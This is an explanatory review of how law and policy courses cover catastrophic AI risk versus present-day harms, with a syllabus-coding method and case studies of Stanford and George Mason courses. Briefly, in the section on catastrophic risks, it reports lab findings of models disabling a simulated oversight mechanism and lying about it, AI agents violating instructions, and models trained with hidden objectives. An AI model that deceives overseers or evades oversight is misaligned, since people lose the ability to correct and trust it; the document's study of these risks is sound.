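# Catastrophic AI risk and present-day harms in law and public policy courses

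## The two groups of AI risk and the courses that teach them

Courses on AI governance teach how governments, courts, companies and professional bodies set rules for artificial intelligence. Law schools and policy schools offer most of them, usually for a single term, and instructors have far more possible material than they can fit in. Much of the argument over what to include concerns two groups of risk: harms that AI systems already cause, and catastrophes that the most capable systems might cause or help people cause.

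### Present-day harms

Present-day harms come from AI systems already in use and include discrimination, privacy loss, consumer deception, defamation and job loss. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, collected many documented cases in its *Preliminary Report*. In one, robocalls used a cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary election. A regulator can take up such a case because there is a recording, a caller and a list of people who answered.

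"Present-day" harms come from AI systems already in use, but the evidence for them may be unsettled and the harm may be serious. The Scientific Panel on AI cited a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing effects near zero. It also noted court cases alleging that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users had led to deaths.

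### Three catastrophic risks

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or contributes to mass death, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Some statutes now give figures for the deaths and the damage. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or never recovers. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can handle many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "frontier AI" in nearly the same way. This review of the science grew out of the summit governments held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

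Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intentions of their developers or of society in ways people cannot correct. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A chatbot that invents a court case does not meet that definition. For loss of control to occur, they write, a system would need both the ability to undermine oversight, for instance by concealing its actions or copying itself to other machines, and a tendency to use that ability harmfully. People would also have to have deployed it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do serious damage.

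The evidence that AI models can undermine oversight and deceive people comes largely from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about their actions. Because the oversight was simulated and the instruction extreme, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they do in ordinary use.

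Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they used evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion does not cover the systems of late 2026. By July 2026 the Scientific Panel on AI saw accumulating evidence of AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) violating their instructions, and found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. When the United Nations (2026) released the Panel's findings, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Bengio chairs one of these bodies and co-chairs the other, so the two reports are not fully independent sources for a syllabus that assigns both. Other experts think the extreme scenarios implausible,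 either because systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch them first.

Weapons uplift is help from AI that makes a person or group more able to build or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Course descriptions often shorten the first four to CBRN. Researchers try to measure uplift by giving some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Because tests with real weapons would be illegal and dangerous, the tasks are usually harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The results are mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks, and earlier studies that found little or no effect but used small samples and weaker models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with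 extra safeguards as a precaution against risks that their tests could not rule out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, a Florida news station, the findings included a request for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help make a virus more harmful. Claude's answer would provide uplift only if it left the person more able to do this than a search engine and a textbook would have.

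Power concentration occurs when AI gives a company, government or small group power that existing checks cannot contain. Bengio and colleagues have chapters on the other two catastrophic risks but not on this one. The Scientific Panel on AI does cover it, reporting that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%, while private firms produced 91% of notable models. The Panel warned that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture".

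However, a large market share is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Tampering is one scenario that attempts this explanation. Someone with access to a model's development inserts a hidden objective, and the model then covertly serves that person in whatever institution adopts it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, Bengio and colleagues report, but nobody has established that the method would work in practice. Because the model in this scenario does what that person intends, rules designed to keep AI obedient would not help much, which is a good reason to teach power concentration separately from loss of control.

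### Two cases that belong to both groups

Present-day harms and catastrophic risks can't be separated neatly by date, because AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening and could become catastrophic. In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies warned of a campaign against a line of Siemens industrial controllers, which run pumps and monitor processes in energy, water and agriculture. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the attackers used AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring software. The agencies called this "an active threat" and listed consequences ranging from stolen data to cascading failures across connected systems. The hackers were still scouting targets and developing their tools, so the worst of these consequences remained possibilities.

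Automation matters because human labour has limited how many attacks a group can run at once. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion and left the critical decisions to people. At that time, nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. A year later, the FBI warned of hackers using AI agents against government and infrastructure. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau listed 102 internet addresses tied to the activity and wanted defenders to contain such attacks automatically. "Largely automated" still implies some human direction, but less than in the 2025 intrusion.

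A class listed as "cybersecurity" on a syllabus could be about liability or national security. An instructor could use the water-pump case to teach liability, asking who had a duty to secure the controller and what the utility owes its customers. The instructor could also use the case to teach national security, asking who should have access to models that are good at finding software flaws.

Surveillance belongs to both groups for a different reason, because it is already a harm and can build up into something much harder to reverse. In one passage, the Scientific Panel on AI describes mass data collection both as a challenge to the right to privacy and as a way for governments and businesses to monitor whole populations and tighten control over them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian governments could lose command of their own institutions, cites political science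 research showing that digital surveillance helps incumbents suppress opposition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes surveillance as a main way states concentrate power and adds that democracies have also significantly increased their investment in it.

Suppose a camera system wrongly matches a woman's face to a suspect's. She has a grievance today and perhaps a lawsuit, and a court can correct the harm. If the same cameras later let a government identify everyone at a protest, they may weaken the people who would have objected to them. This is the failure of correction that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires. Higher spending does not prove that it has happened in any democracy, but this example suggests that size and reversibility separate the two groups of risk better than timing does.

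### How the courses work

Most AI governance courses are electives. A weekly seminar may have 12 meetings, while a course that meets twice a week may have as many as 28. Law or policy faculty usually teach these courses and choose the content. Unlike contracts courses, they have no required content set by a bar examination. Some instructors assign a casebook, which is a textbook of edited court decisions, statutes and commentary. Others compile their own reading list and revise it each year.

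Stanford Law School's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* illustrates how much freedom there is in designing these courses. In spring 2025 it was a two-unit course with a research paper, and its description covered privacy, intellectual property, civil rights and national security but didn't mention frontier AI. By autumn it was a three-unit course with policy briefs as well as a final paper. A law professor, a political philosopher and a computer scientist taught it together. The new description opened with frontier AI and predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks. Harvard Kennedy School's introductory course DPI-685 has no prerequisites, and its description ranges from privacy and fairness to AGI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and AI that does research and development autonomously.

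Public syllabi come mainly from well-known US schools such as Harvard and Stanford, which are hardly typical. It is much harder to find out what students read at a regional law school or at most universities outside the United States, and this limits nearly all the evidence about this kind of teaching.

Updating a reading list can also change the balance of a course unintentionally. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The new edition still covers fraud, sexual imagery made without consent, and jobs, but an instructor who switches to it has to find material on discrimination elsewhere.

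Many reports on "AI courses" are about training in how to use AI in legal practice, rather than courses on AI risk. Danielle Conway and Richard Moberly, both law deans, and Kellye Testy, who heads the Association of American Law Schools, surveyed this training in Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Education Pushes Skills, Clinics, and Healthy Skepticism* (2026). Suffolk and Arizona State require first-year law students to take AI literacy courses. Drake and Boston University offer certificates, and the University of Pennsylvania runs bootcamps. Students in these programmes learn, for example, when they may put client material into an AI tool and how to check the output for invented citations.

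There is some overlap with governance, since the three also describe professors who connect AI to privacy, consumer protection and employment law. Their article does not mention loss of control, weapons uplift or power concentration. A count of law schools that teach "AI" is therefore poor evidence about governance teaching, and a compulsory first-year course does not show that every student has been taught about catastrophic risk. The rest of the comparison leaves out courses on legal practice with AI.

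### Why 2023 is the usual dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. The Scientific Panel on AI compares this with the World Wide Web, which took about 15 years to reach a billion users. Instructors planning courses for 2023 could assume that many of their students had used a general-purpose model, which had not been true a year earlier.

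In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Bengio signed it, as did his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument or policy, but the signatures mattered for teaching because an instructor could no longer easily treat extinction as a worry confined to people outside the field. Accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics still dispute how seriously to take the risk. In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park emphasised risks at the frontier of AI and also recognised its effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

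These events came so close together that a reader cannot tell from a 2024 syllabus which of them influenced its author. A new session on frontier AI might equally be a response to the extinction statement or to students using ChatGPT in class.

Anyone judging or planning such a course needs to know which risks instructors teach as problems that law and policy must solve, and which they only mention. Teaching a risk as a problem means having students work on it, for instance by comparing rules that might reduce it or deciding who should pay if the harm occurs. The Stanford and Harvard descriptions both name AGI, but readers can't tell from either one whether students spend a week on how to regulate it or hear the term once in the opening lecture.

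## How to judge what a syllabus treats as a serious policy problem

A course's session list, reading list and grading rules are better evidence of its priorities than the course description, because they show how the instructors plan to use their students' time. A reader who checks them for each risk, using criteria set in advance, can compare courses and cite the line that supports each judgement.

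### What to record

The coder, meaning the person who reads the syllabus and fills in the table, should choose the risks before opening the document, so that the instructors' headings don't shape the list. Two or three present-day harms, such as discrimination and privacy loss, plus the three catastrophic risks are enough to start with. For each risk, record:

1. how many class meetings cover it
2. whether the reading on it is required or optional, and how long it is
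3. where in the term it comes, and whether it comes back
4. whether the instructors attach a legal or policy instrument to it, such as a statute, a liability rule or a testing requirement
5. whether every student must do graded work on it, or may choose to
6. whether students have to attend

Session share turns the number of meetings into a percentage:

session share = class meetings on the risk ÷ all class meetings

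A session split between two subjects counts as half for each. If antitrust takes up half of two sessions in a 20-session course, its session share is 5%.

This formula treats a lecture with 13 pages of reading the same as one with 200. A page-weighted version corrects for that:

page share = required pages on the risk ÷ all required pages

A page count should treat each reading separately, because a lecture on one subject often comes with texts on several others. It should include a text assigned twice only once and exclude optional readings.

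A topic's place in the schedule matters because students can't easily write about something they have not yet studied. They can draw on a session from the second week in every later assignment, but by the last week they may have already handed in most of their graded work.

Grade weights also need careful reading. Geng, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis*, coded 23 public syllabi for courses on programming with AI and recorded the weight of each type of assignment. In courses with a project, it counted for 30% to 85% of the grade, so a reader can infer little about a project's importance from its presence alone. If the course materials did not state a feature of an assignment, the coder left it blank.

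Coders should distinguish between a syllabus that leaves out a risk and one that gives too little information to tell. In *Evaluating 21st-Century Competencies in Postsecondary Curricula with Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders judged how far 200 course documents covered general skills such as writing. They used one mark for skills clearly unrelated to the course and another for documents with too little information to judge. Session schedules were the least informative type of document, with too little information in up to 45% of judgements, and detailed descriptions of learning activities were the most informative. Missing information is probably less of a problem for risks than for skills, because a lecture title usually shows the subject but seldom shows what students will have to do. Coders should therefore read the assignment instructions as closely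 as the list of lectures.

### Why a bare mention scores low

Catalogue descriptions can be misleading. Stanford Law School's autumn 2025 description of *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Law 4052) lists autonomous vehicles and weapons, but neither appears in the title or summary of any lecture. The description also omits privacy and civil rights, which the previous spring's description had named, yet privacy and discrimination each had a full lecture that autumn, with 129 and 218 pages of reading respectively.

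Researchers who study policy documents also have to distinguish mentioning a risk from covering it well. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) measures breadth and depth separately across 684 federal documents. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those that also cover it well. Courses that mention the same harms can also differ widely in depth. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) examined six courses, all of which addressed harms such as bias and surveillance. A yes-or-no count would have scored all six the same, even though some tied each harm to choices about data, design or evaluation and others kept to broad criticism of platforms.

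A short scale captures most of the difference:

- 0: no session or required reading covers the risk.
- 1: the instructors only mention it, in the course description or as one position in a debate.
- 2: at least one session has required reading and deals with an instrument meant to prevent the harm or compensate for it.
- 3: the same, and every student does graded work on it.
- Unclear: the syllabus has too little information to decide.

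A debate about whether AI might destroy humanity gets a low score because a student can argue well that the danger is remote without ever choosing between licensing developers and making them liable. Whether to regulate a risk at all is also a policy question, and often a hard one, but the score depends on what students get to practise. In the Stanford lecture on bias, the instructors take it for granted that biased algorithms exist, and students compare technical measures of fairness and study where they differ from civil rights law. A debate that ends with students choosing between rules deserves a 2.

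### Stanford's 20 lectures

Stanford Law School's syllabus for autumn 2025 is a good test because it is detailed, with a summary of every lecture, page counts for most readings and separate grading rules for law students. Nate Persily, a law professor, taught the course with the political philosopher Rob Reich and two computer scientists, Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo. The class met twice a week from 22 September to 3 December.

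Under a strict rule, a lecture counts only if its title refers to existential or catastrophic risk. Only the last lecture, whose title includes "Existential Risks", meets this rule. It makes up 5% of the sessions.

Under a broad rule, a lecture counts if its summary or readings deal with extreme risks, law for frontier models, companies' safety frameworks or risks from AI agents. Seven lectures (35%) meet this rule, and four more are open to dispute.

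| Lecture | Relevant content | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Competing visions of AI | Arguments for managing extreme risks | Yes |
| 7. EU law | AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models | Yes |
| 8. US law | California bills on testing large models | Yes |
| 12. National security | Misuse, dual-use models, oversight of training | Yes, weakly |
| 13. Governance inside companies | Developers' safety frameworks | Yes |
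| 17. AI agents | Risks from many interacting agents | Yes |
| 20. The future of AI governance | Existential risk | Yes (also strict) |
| 2. History | Control of nuclear power and biotechnology | Disputed |
| 11. Hardware and energy | Control of computing power | Disputed |
| 14. Evaluations | Tests that inform release decisions | Disputed |
| 15. Data and access | Whether to release model weights openly | Disputed |

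Each disputed lecture could reasonably be counted either way. Lecture 2 covers technologies that governments have long treated as capable of catastrophe, but its summary presents them as history, and the only reading on the atomic bomb is optional. Lecture 11 includes a RAND workshop report on controls built into chips, which might one day limit who can train a dangerous model, but most of the lecture's readings are about energy and emissions. The evaluations in Lecture 14 could detect a model's ability to deceive or its tendency to discriminate. Four of the eight readings in Lecture 15 are about open models and how developers release them, and one of those weighs the risks of open-sourcing highly capable models. But the lecture summary focuses mainly on transparency, along with free expression and creators' rights.

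In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) propose leaving such cases unresolved and calculating the share twice, first counting every ambiguous item as a no and then counting every one as a yes. They advise treating an item as ambiguous whenever another coding is defensible. Lecture 12 is probably ambiguous too, because it qualifies only through brief references to misuse, dual-use models (ones with both civilian and military applications) and international oversight of training. If it is treated that way, the share under the broad rule ranges from 6 to 11 lectures, or 30% to 55%. Anyone who quotes "a third of the course" should also give this range and the 5% from the strict rule.

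#### The first lecture and the last

The summaries of the first and last lectures mention extreme risk by name. For Lecture 1, the instructors require 132 pages of reading: *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence; *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects slower and more ordinary change; and a third essay on unresolved debates. The optional list includes 16 pages made up of an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks and the executive summary of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review. A student could therefore finish the required reading with a good knowledge of the two rival visions but without opening the scientific review.

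The subject came up again in Lecture 20, on 3 December. By then the non-law students had handed in a philosophy paper and a group policy memo, and their remaining assignment was due two days later. Each of the three was worth 30% of the grade. The lecture summary presents existential risk as one of several plausible futures, along with the eradication of disease and incremental progress. It mentions no law or policy instrument, though one of the 16 readings sets out a strategy for superintelligence.

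The position is weaker still for law students. They could miss no more than two lectures if they wanted to be eligible for Honors, but the instructors did not expect them at Lectures 19 and 20, the last two, which fell in the law school's reading period. Of the other 18 lectures, none passes the strict rule and six (33%) pass the broad one.

Law students missed Lecture 19, on antitrust and defamation, but they lost little because nearly all of its readings came from earlier weeks. They also missed Lecture 20, the only class that assigned a review of the evidence for existential risk. The stated reason is a calendar clash, so their absence affected what they learned but isn't evidence that the instructors thought the subject unimportant for lawyers.

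#### What the pages add

The required readings with page counts in the syllabus total about 2,590 pages, counting repeated texts once. Only a few lectures label their readings "required", but the total includes unlabelled readings because the instructors expect students to complete everything they assign. Judging by title, eleven readings fit the broad rule because they are about extreme risk, law for frontier models, safety frameworks or the governance of agents. Together they run to 359 pages, or 14% of the total, well below the 35% session share.

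The figure depends heavily on the counting method. If a coder credits all the reading for the seven lectures to catastrophic risk, the figure rises to 45%, because the count then includes a 101-page United Nations report and 68 pages on the terms of use of AI products. Only one required reading, 13 pages long, has "existential risk" in its title.

These figures are rough. About 17 readings have no page count, including all the readings for Lecture 9, on governance outside the United States and Europe, so that lecture adds nothing to the total. Three long texts are listed at a combined 214 pages, but the instructors let students skim them or assign only part of them. Page share can therefore show a large imbalance, but it is too imprecise to rank two courses that are a few percentage points apart.

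#### The coding table

| Risk | Lectures (session share) | Required pages (page share) | Week | Instrument | Law students expected? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 1 (5%) | 218 (8%) | 2 | Civil rights law | Yes | 2 |
| Privacy loss | 1 (5%) | 129 (5%) | 3 | Data protection law | Yes | 2 |
| Existential or extreme risk | 2 (10%) | 118 (5%) | 1 and 10 | None in summaries | Week 1 only | 1 |
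| Risks from AI agents | 1 (5%) | 100 (4%) | 9 | Proposals for governing agents | Yes | 2 |
| Weapons uplift | Unclear | Unclear | 6, if at all | Export controls | Yes | Unclear |
| Power concentration, as market power | Two halves (5%) | 147 (6%) | 5 and 10 | Antitrust law | Week 5 only | 2 |

The table has no column for graded work because every row would have the same entry. Students could choose to work on the risk, but none had to. Law students wrote a research paper of at least 25 pages on any topic within the course. The other students designed a test for a model capability of their choice, and the instructors suggested deception, persuasion and fairness as examples. A student could spend the term's largest projects on loss of control or avoid it entirely. This is why no risk, including discrimination, scores 3.

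Existential risk scores lower than discrimination, despite its larger share of sessions, because the summaries of the lectures that name it don't include an instrument. Lecture 8 covers the testing thresholds in two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Lecture 13 includes Anthropic's scaling policy and an assessment of whether such frameworks can do their job. Both are serious policy sessions about the most capable models, but their summaries don't mention existential or catastrophic risk. If the instructors made the connection aloud in Lecture 8, existential risk deserves a 2, but a coder with only the syllabus cannot know whether they did.

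No lecture summary mentions chemical, biological or cyber weapons, although Lecture 12 may well have covered weapons uplift under "misuse risk". Loss of control doesn't appear by name either. The closest match is Lecture 17, which covers agents that use tools and pursue goals and includes a law review article on how to govern them.

The course covers power concentration mainly as an antitrust issue. Half of Lecture 10 covers how access to computing power and control of foundation models could entrench a company's market power, and what remedies might help. Lecture 19 covers monopoly again, with the same two long articles. The 2 in the table is for market power only. Antitrust is one of society's existing checks on power, so a class on it mostly covers whether that check works, not what happens after such checks fail. The privacy lecture touches on surveillance, and Lecture 12 on rivalry between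 states, but no lecture summary covers a government or faction using AI to escape control by courts and voters. The course would score 0 or 1 if it were coded for that risk.

### How such coding goes wrong

#### The sample

Coders can only use the syllabi they can get. For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) searched online for syllabi from courses on AI fairness and ethics and appealed to other teachers, but the appeals brought in very little. They ended up with 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions, only one of them a historically Black college or university, and they blame paywalls and restricted access for the small number. Nobody knows whether relying on accessible syllabi makes teaching about catastrophic risk look more or less common than it is. Instructors who publish their syllabi may be more eager to take up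 new subjects, or they may work at universities that host course websites.

Even public materials have gaps. Among the 23 courses that Geng and colleagues coded, 18 had public information on topics, 14 had ordinary percentage grades and 12 had learning objectives. A table of AI governance courses will have similar gaps, so each percentage needs its own denominator. Coders should also save a dated copy of every syllabus they use, because the website of a Harvard course in that sample had gone offline by the time the study came out.

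#### Plans and teaching

Instructors sometimes change a syllabus during the course. The Stanford syllabus is dated 19 September 2025, but Lecture 19 includes a newspaper article from 12 November. The instructors had warned that they might revise readings until two weeks before a lecture. According to a note on Lecture 20, its readings were combined from two previous sessions. The instructors most likely merged two planned classes near the end and used the free slot for antitrust and defamation, whose readings students already had. If so, the September plan gave more time to the long-term future of AI than the students got, and a coder working from that version would have calculated a different session share.

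Guest speakers add uncertainty because a reading list doesn't show what they said in class. Elizabeth Kelly, the former director of the US AI Safety Institute, was the guest for Lecture 8. Under the heading "US Law and Policy", she could have discussed dangerous capabilities in frontier models or the politics of an executive order. Kelly had also taught the spring 2025 version of the course with Persily and Florence G'sell, who returned in the autumn as a guest on privacy. The best way to find out what a session covered is to ask the instructor or a student. If that isn't possible, a reader can mark the guest sessions and check how much the result depends on them.

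Staff changes also complicate comparisons between years. The spring and autumn 2025 versions had different teaching teams, so a shift in emphasis might reflect who was teaching more than a change in anyone's views. Stanford Law School lists the same four instructors for autumn 2026, which makes that year's syllabus the better comparison.

#### Two coders, two answers

Trained coders can disagree substantially about the same syllabi. Before their main round of coding, Xu and colleagues had both coders mark the same sample and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two of the three lists of skills, kappa was only 0.29 and 0.17. Most of the disagreement came from an ambiguous instruction about whether to consider the course's subject when the text gave little detail. After the researchers clarified it, the coders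 marked the sample again and kappa rose above 0.9 on both lists. Some of that improvement must come from having already discussed the same documents, so new documents would be a harder test.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested clearer instructions and saw a smaller gain. Three doctoral students classified political texts with vague instructions and then with clearer ones, and their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a similar scale. Clear rules help a lot, but some ambiguity remains.

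So few lectures pass the strict rule that percentage agreement between coders can be misleading. Suppose one coder marks Lecture 20 and the other marks nothing. They agree on 19 of 20 lectures, or 95%, but kappa is zero because they disagree on the only lecture either of them marked. Coders should report the disputed lectures by name rather than rely on percentage agreement.

Geng and colleagues used a procedure that is easy to copy. Three coders worked through 93 topics together over three rounds, comparing labels and refining definitions after each. When their agreement reached 0.80, they divided the remaining 118 among themselves. This would be excessive for a single syllabus. Two people who code it separately and then compare notes will find most of the problems.

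#### Language models that miscount

A chatbot can miscount when asked for totals across a set of syllabi. When Andrews and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, all 24 syllabi and asked for important statistics, it got simple counts wrong and reported more syllabi than the set contained. Loosely worded prompts produced words like "many" and "several" instead of numbers. The researchers wrote much more specific prompts and checked the counts by hand before reporting them.

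The best models are now far better than GPT-4o-mini, which removes part of the problem. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with human coders on tasks from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. Deciding whether a single lecture fits a clear rule is a similar task, so a recent model should do it about as well as a careful graduate student. Xu and colleagues found that models tended to overstate what a course covers, for instance by treating any exam as involving writing, but the newest model they tested was GPT-4o.

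Models have had more persistent trouble adding up the results. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, items that every model could judge correctly one at a time, then asked for totals over many items at once. Accuracy slipped gradually at first, dropped noticeably beyond 200 items and fell below 20% at 2,000. A course with 20 lectures is well below the 200-item point, but 24 such courses would have 480 lectures and exceed it.

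Models that reason step by step before answering count more accurately. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested 12 groups of models on counting items hidden in a passage. Without reasoning, the typical model was always right with 3 items in a short passage and never right with 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, though accuracy still fell as passages grew longer. More capable models have come out since both sets of tests, but a total is still worth checking because it takes only a minute.

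A coder who wants a model's help should therefore give it one lecture at a time, with the written rule, and ask for "yes", "no" or "unclear" along with the words it relied on. The coder can then add up the answers in a spreadsheet. It is also worth using two or three different models, because Nakamura and colleagues found that models' answers differed far more on texts that divided the human coders. A person should start by reading the lectures on which the models' answers differ.

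## What surveys and dated syllabi show about change after 2023

Tracking whether teaching has changed since 2023 requires surveys from different years or syllabi from several editions of the same course, because a single syllabus shows only what one course covered in one term. At least six surveys are relevant, but most cover ethics or computing courses, and the most useful series of syllabi comes from a single law school.

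### Surveys of courses from before ChatGPT

Some students were studying superintelligence well before ChatGPT came out. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 31 AI ethics courses at 22 US universities, sorting topics from their schedules, reading lists and descriptions into agreed categories. Bias appeared in 87% of the courses, automation and robots in 71%, law and policy in 55% and privacy in 32%. The category "Future of AI" appeared in 26%, or about eight courses. It included superintelligence and the "singularity", a hypothetical point after which machines improve too fast for people to keep up.

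The 26% figure is a poor measure of teaching about catastrophic risk because "Future of AI" also covered the future of jobs, and the researchers put the existential threat from AI under philosophy and morality, which appeared in 45% of courses. Some courses covered the public argument between Elon Musk, who wanted early regulation of AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who considered Musk's fears harmful. That counts as a mention on the scale in the previous section, unless students also had to choose between rules. The researchers warned that their categories overlapped and that their sample probably overrepresented instructors active on social media.

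The main early count of law school courses on AI is Johnson and Shen's *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They searched the online catalogues of 197 US law schools for words such as "artificial" and "robot", and included a course if at least a third of it concerned law and AI. Through the 2019–20 academic year, 26% of the schools offered or had recently offered such a course, and 13% had more than one. Higher-ranked schools were more likely to offer at least one. Johnson and Shen also emailed 75 of the professors to check their entries, and 47% replied. They counted 115 courses but thought they had missed some, partly because some schools keep their listings behind a password.

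This survey shows how many schools taught the subject but not how instructors divided their sessions, because Johnson and Shen put each whole course into one of seven categories based on its title and description. The 26% is far too old to quote as a current figure. Johnson and Shen also recommended that every such course include "anticipatory governance", or planning for rapid change, so the idea that law students should prepare for future AI predates ChatGPT.

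*Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education* (Javed, Nasir and colleagues, 2023) examines the content of 166 courses at 105 universities. Software grouped words that tend to occur together into ten topics, which two experts then named. Five topics were about course administration, and the others were media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. None was catastrophic risk, but the method could easily miss a subject taught for one week in a few courses. Only five of the 166 courses came from law departments. Data security made up 45% of the content in those five, but one unusual syllabus could change that figure a lot.

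This paper appeared at a 2023 conference, but the researchers collected most of their syllabi in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. They took 123 of the 166 syllabi from a list kept by Casey Fiesler, a co-author of the 2020 survey. That survey seems to have used an earlier version of the same list. If the two surveys agree, that is partly because they share courses.

### Surveys since 2023

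*Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much recent courses cover catastrophic risk. Hooper searched Google in summer 2025 for AI ethics syllabi and kept 24 from 2023 to 2025, nearly all from research-intensive universities. She sorted their topics into four groups. Of the 285 entries, 127 were in "Here and Now", which covers present and near-future uses of AI, and nine (3%) were in "Beyond the Horizon", which covers AGI, the singularity and other hypothetical futures.

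Those nine entries came from at most nine of the 24 courses. They also leave out some catastrophic risks. A class on whether today's models help people make biological weapons would belong in "Here and Now" because it concerns existing systems. Hooper did the coding herself and a second scholar reviewed it, with agreement of at least 70%, so a few changed judgements could make a large difference to a group of nine. She did not report the groups by year, so her survey can't show whether the share was rising.

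Hooper and Lunn (2024), in *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, split 45 public syllabi into those from before 2023 and those from 2023 onwards, and reported that the topics had changed. Their short paper shows the change in a chart but does not measure its size. The two groups also contain different courses, so the change may simply reflect a different mix of departments. Across all 45 syllabi, the leading topics were data, bias, privacy and fairness.

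*AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025), a much larger survey, covered 3,395 computing syllabi from leading Indian engineering institutions. Only 75, about 2%, had any substantive content on AI ethics, and 60% of those gave it a single session. Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42% of the 75 and bias in 18%. "AI safety and robustness" appeared in 16%, or 12 courses, but the theme mostly covered reliability and resistance to attack, along with some emerging risks from large language models. None of the survey's eight themes was loss of control or weapons uplift, although its literature review cites a California report's warning about biological and nuclear risks.

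Percentages from these surveys are not directly comparable. Bias appears in 87% of courses in the 2020 survey and 18% in the Indian one because the US courses were entirely about ethics, whereas most of the Indian ones were technical courses with only an hour or two for it. The gap does not reflect a collapse of interest in bias. None of the six surveys measures how much class time law or policy courses give to catastrophic risk, so the best evidence on that is the syllabi themselves.

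### One law course over three springs

George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School has posted full reading lists for three spring editions of *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence*. Jaffer (2024) taught the first edition alone, and Matthew Ferraro joined him for the 2025 and 2026 editions (Ferraro and Jaffer). The format hardly changed, with 13 two-hour classes, 10 to 20 students and a final exam. All three editions came after ChatGPT's release, so they can show what changed between 2024 and 2026 but not how the subject was taught before ChatGPT.

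The table gives the number of classes on each subject, with half a class for each where a class was split between two.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory classes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Present-day harms | 1½ | 2 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity, outside the national security class | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| National security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI in war | 1 | 1 | 1 |
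| US federal regulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| US state regulation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| EU regulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| International and voluntary agreements | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AI in law schools and legal practice | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share of classes on present-day harms nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%. National security, the subject most concerned with catastrophic risk, stayed at one class in 13, or 8%. In these classes, the attention to extreme risk in 2023 did not displace older subjects.

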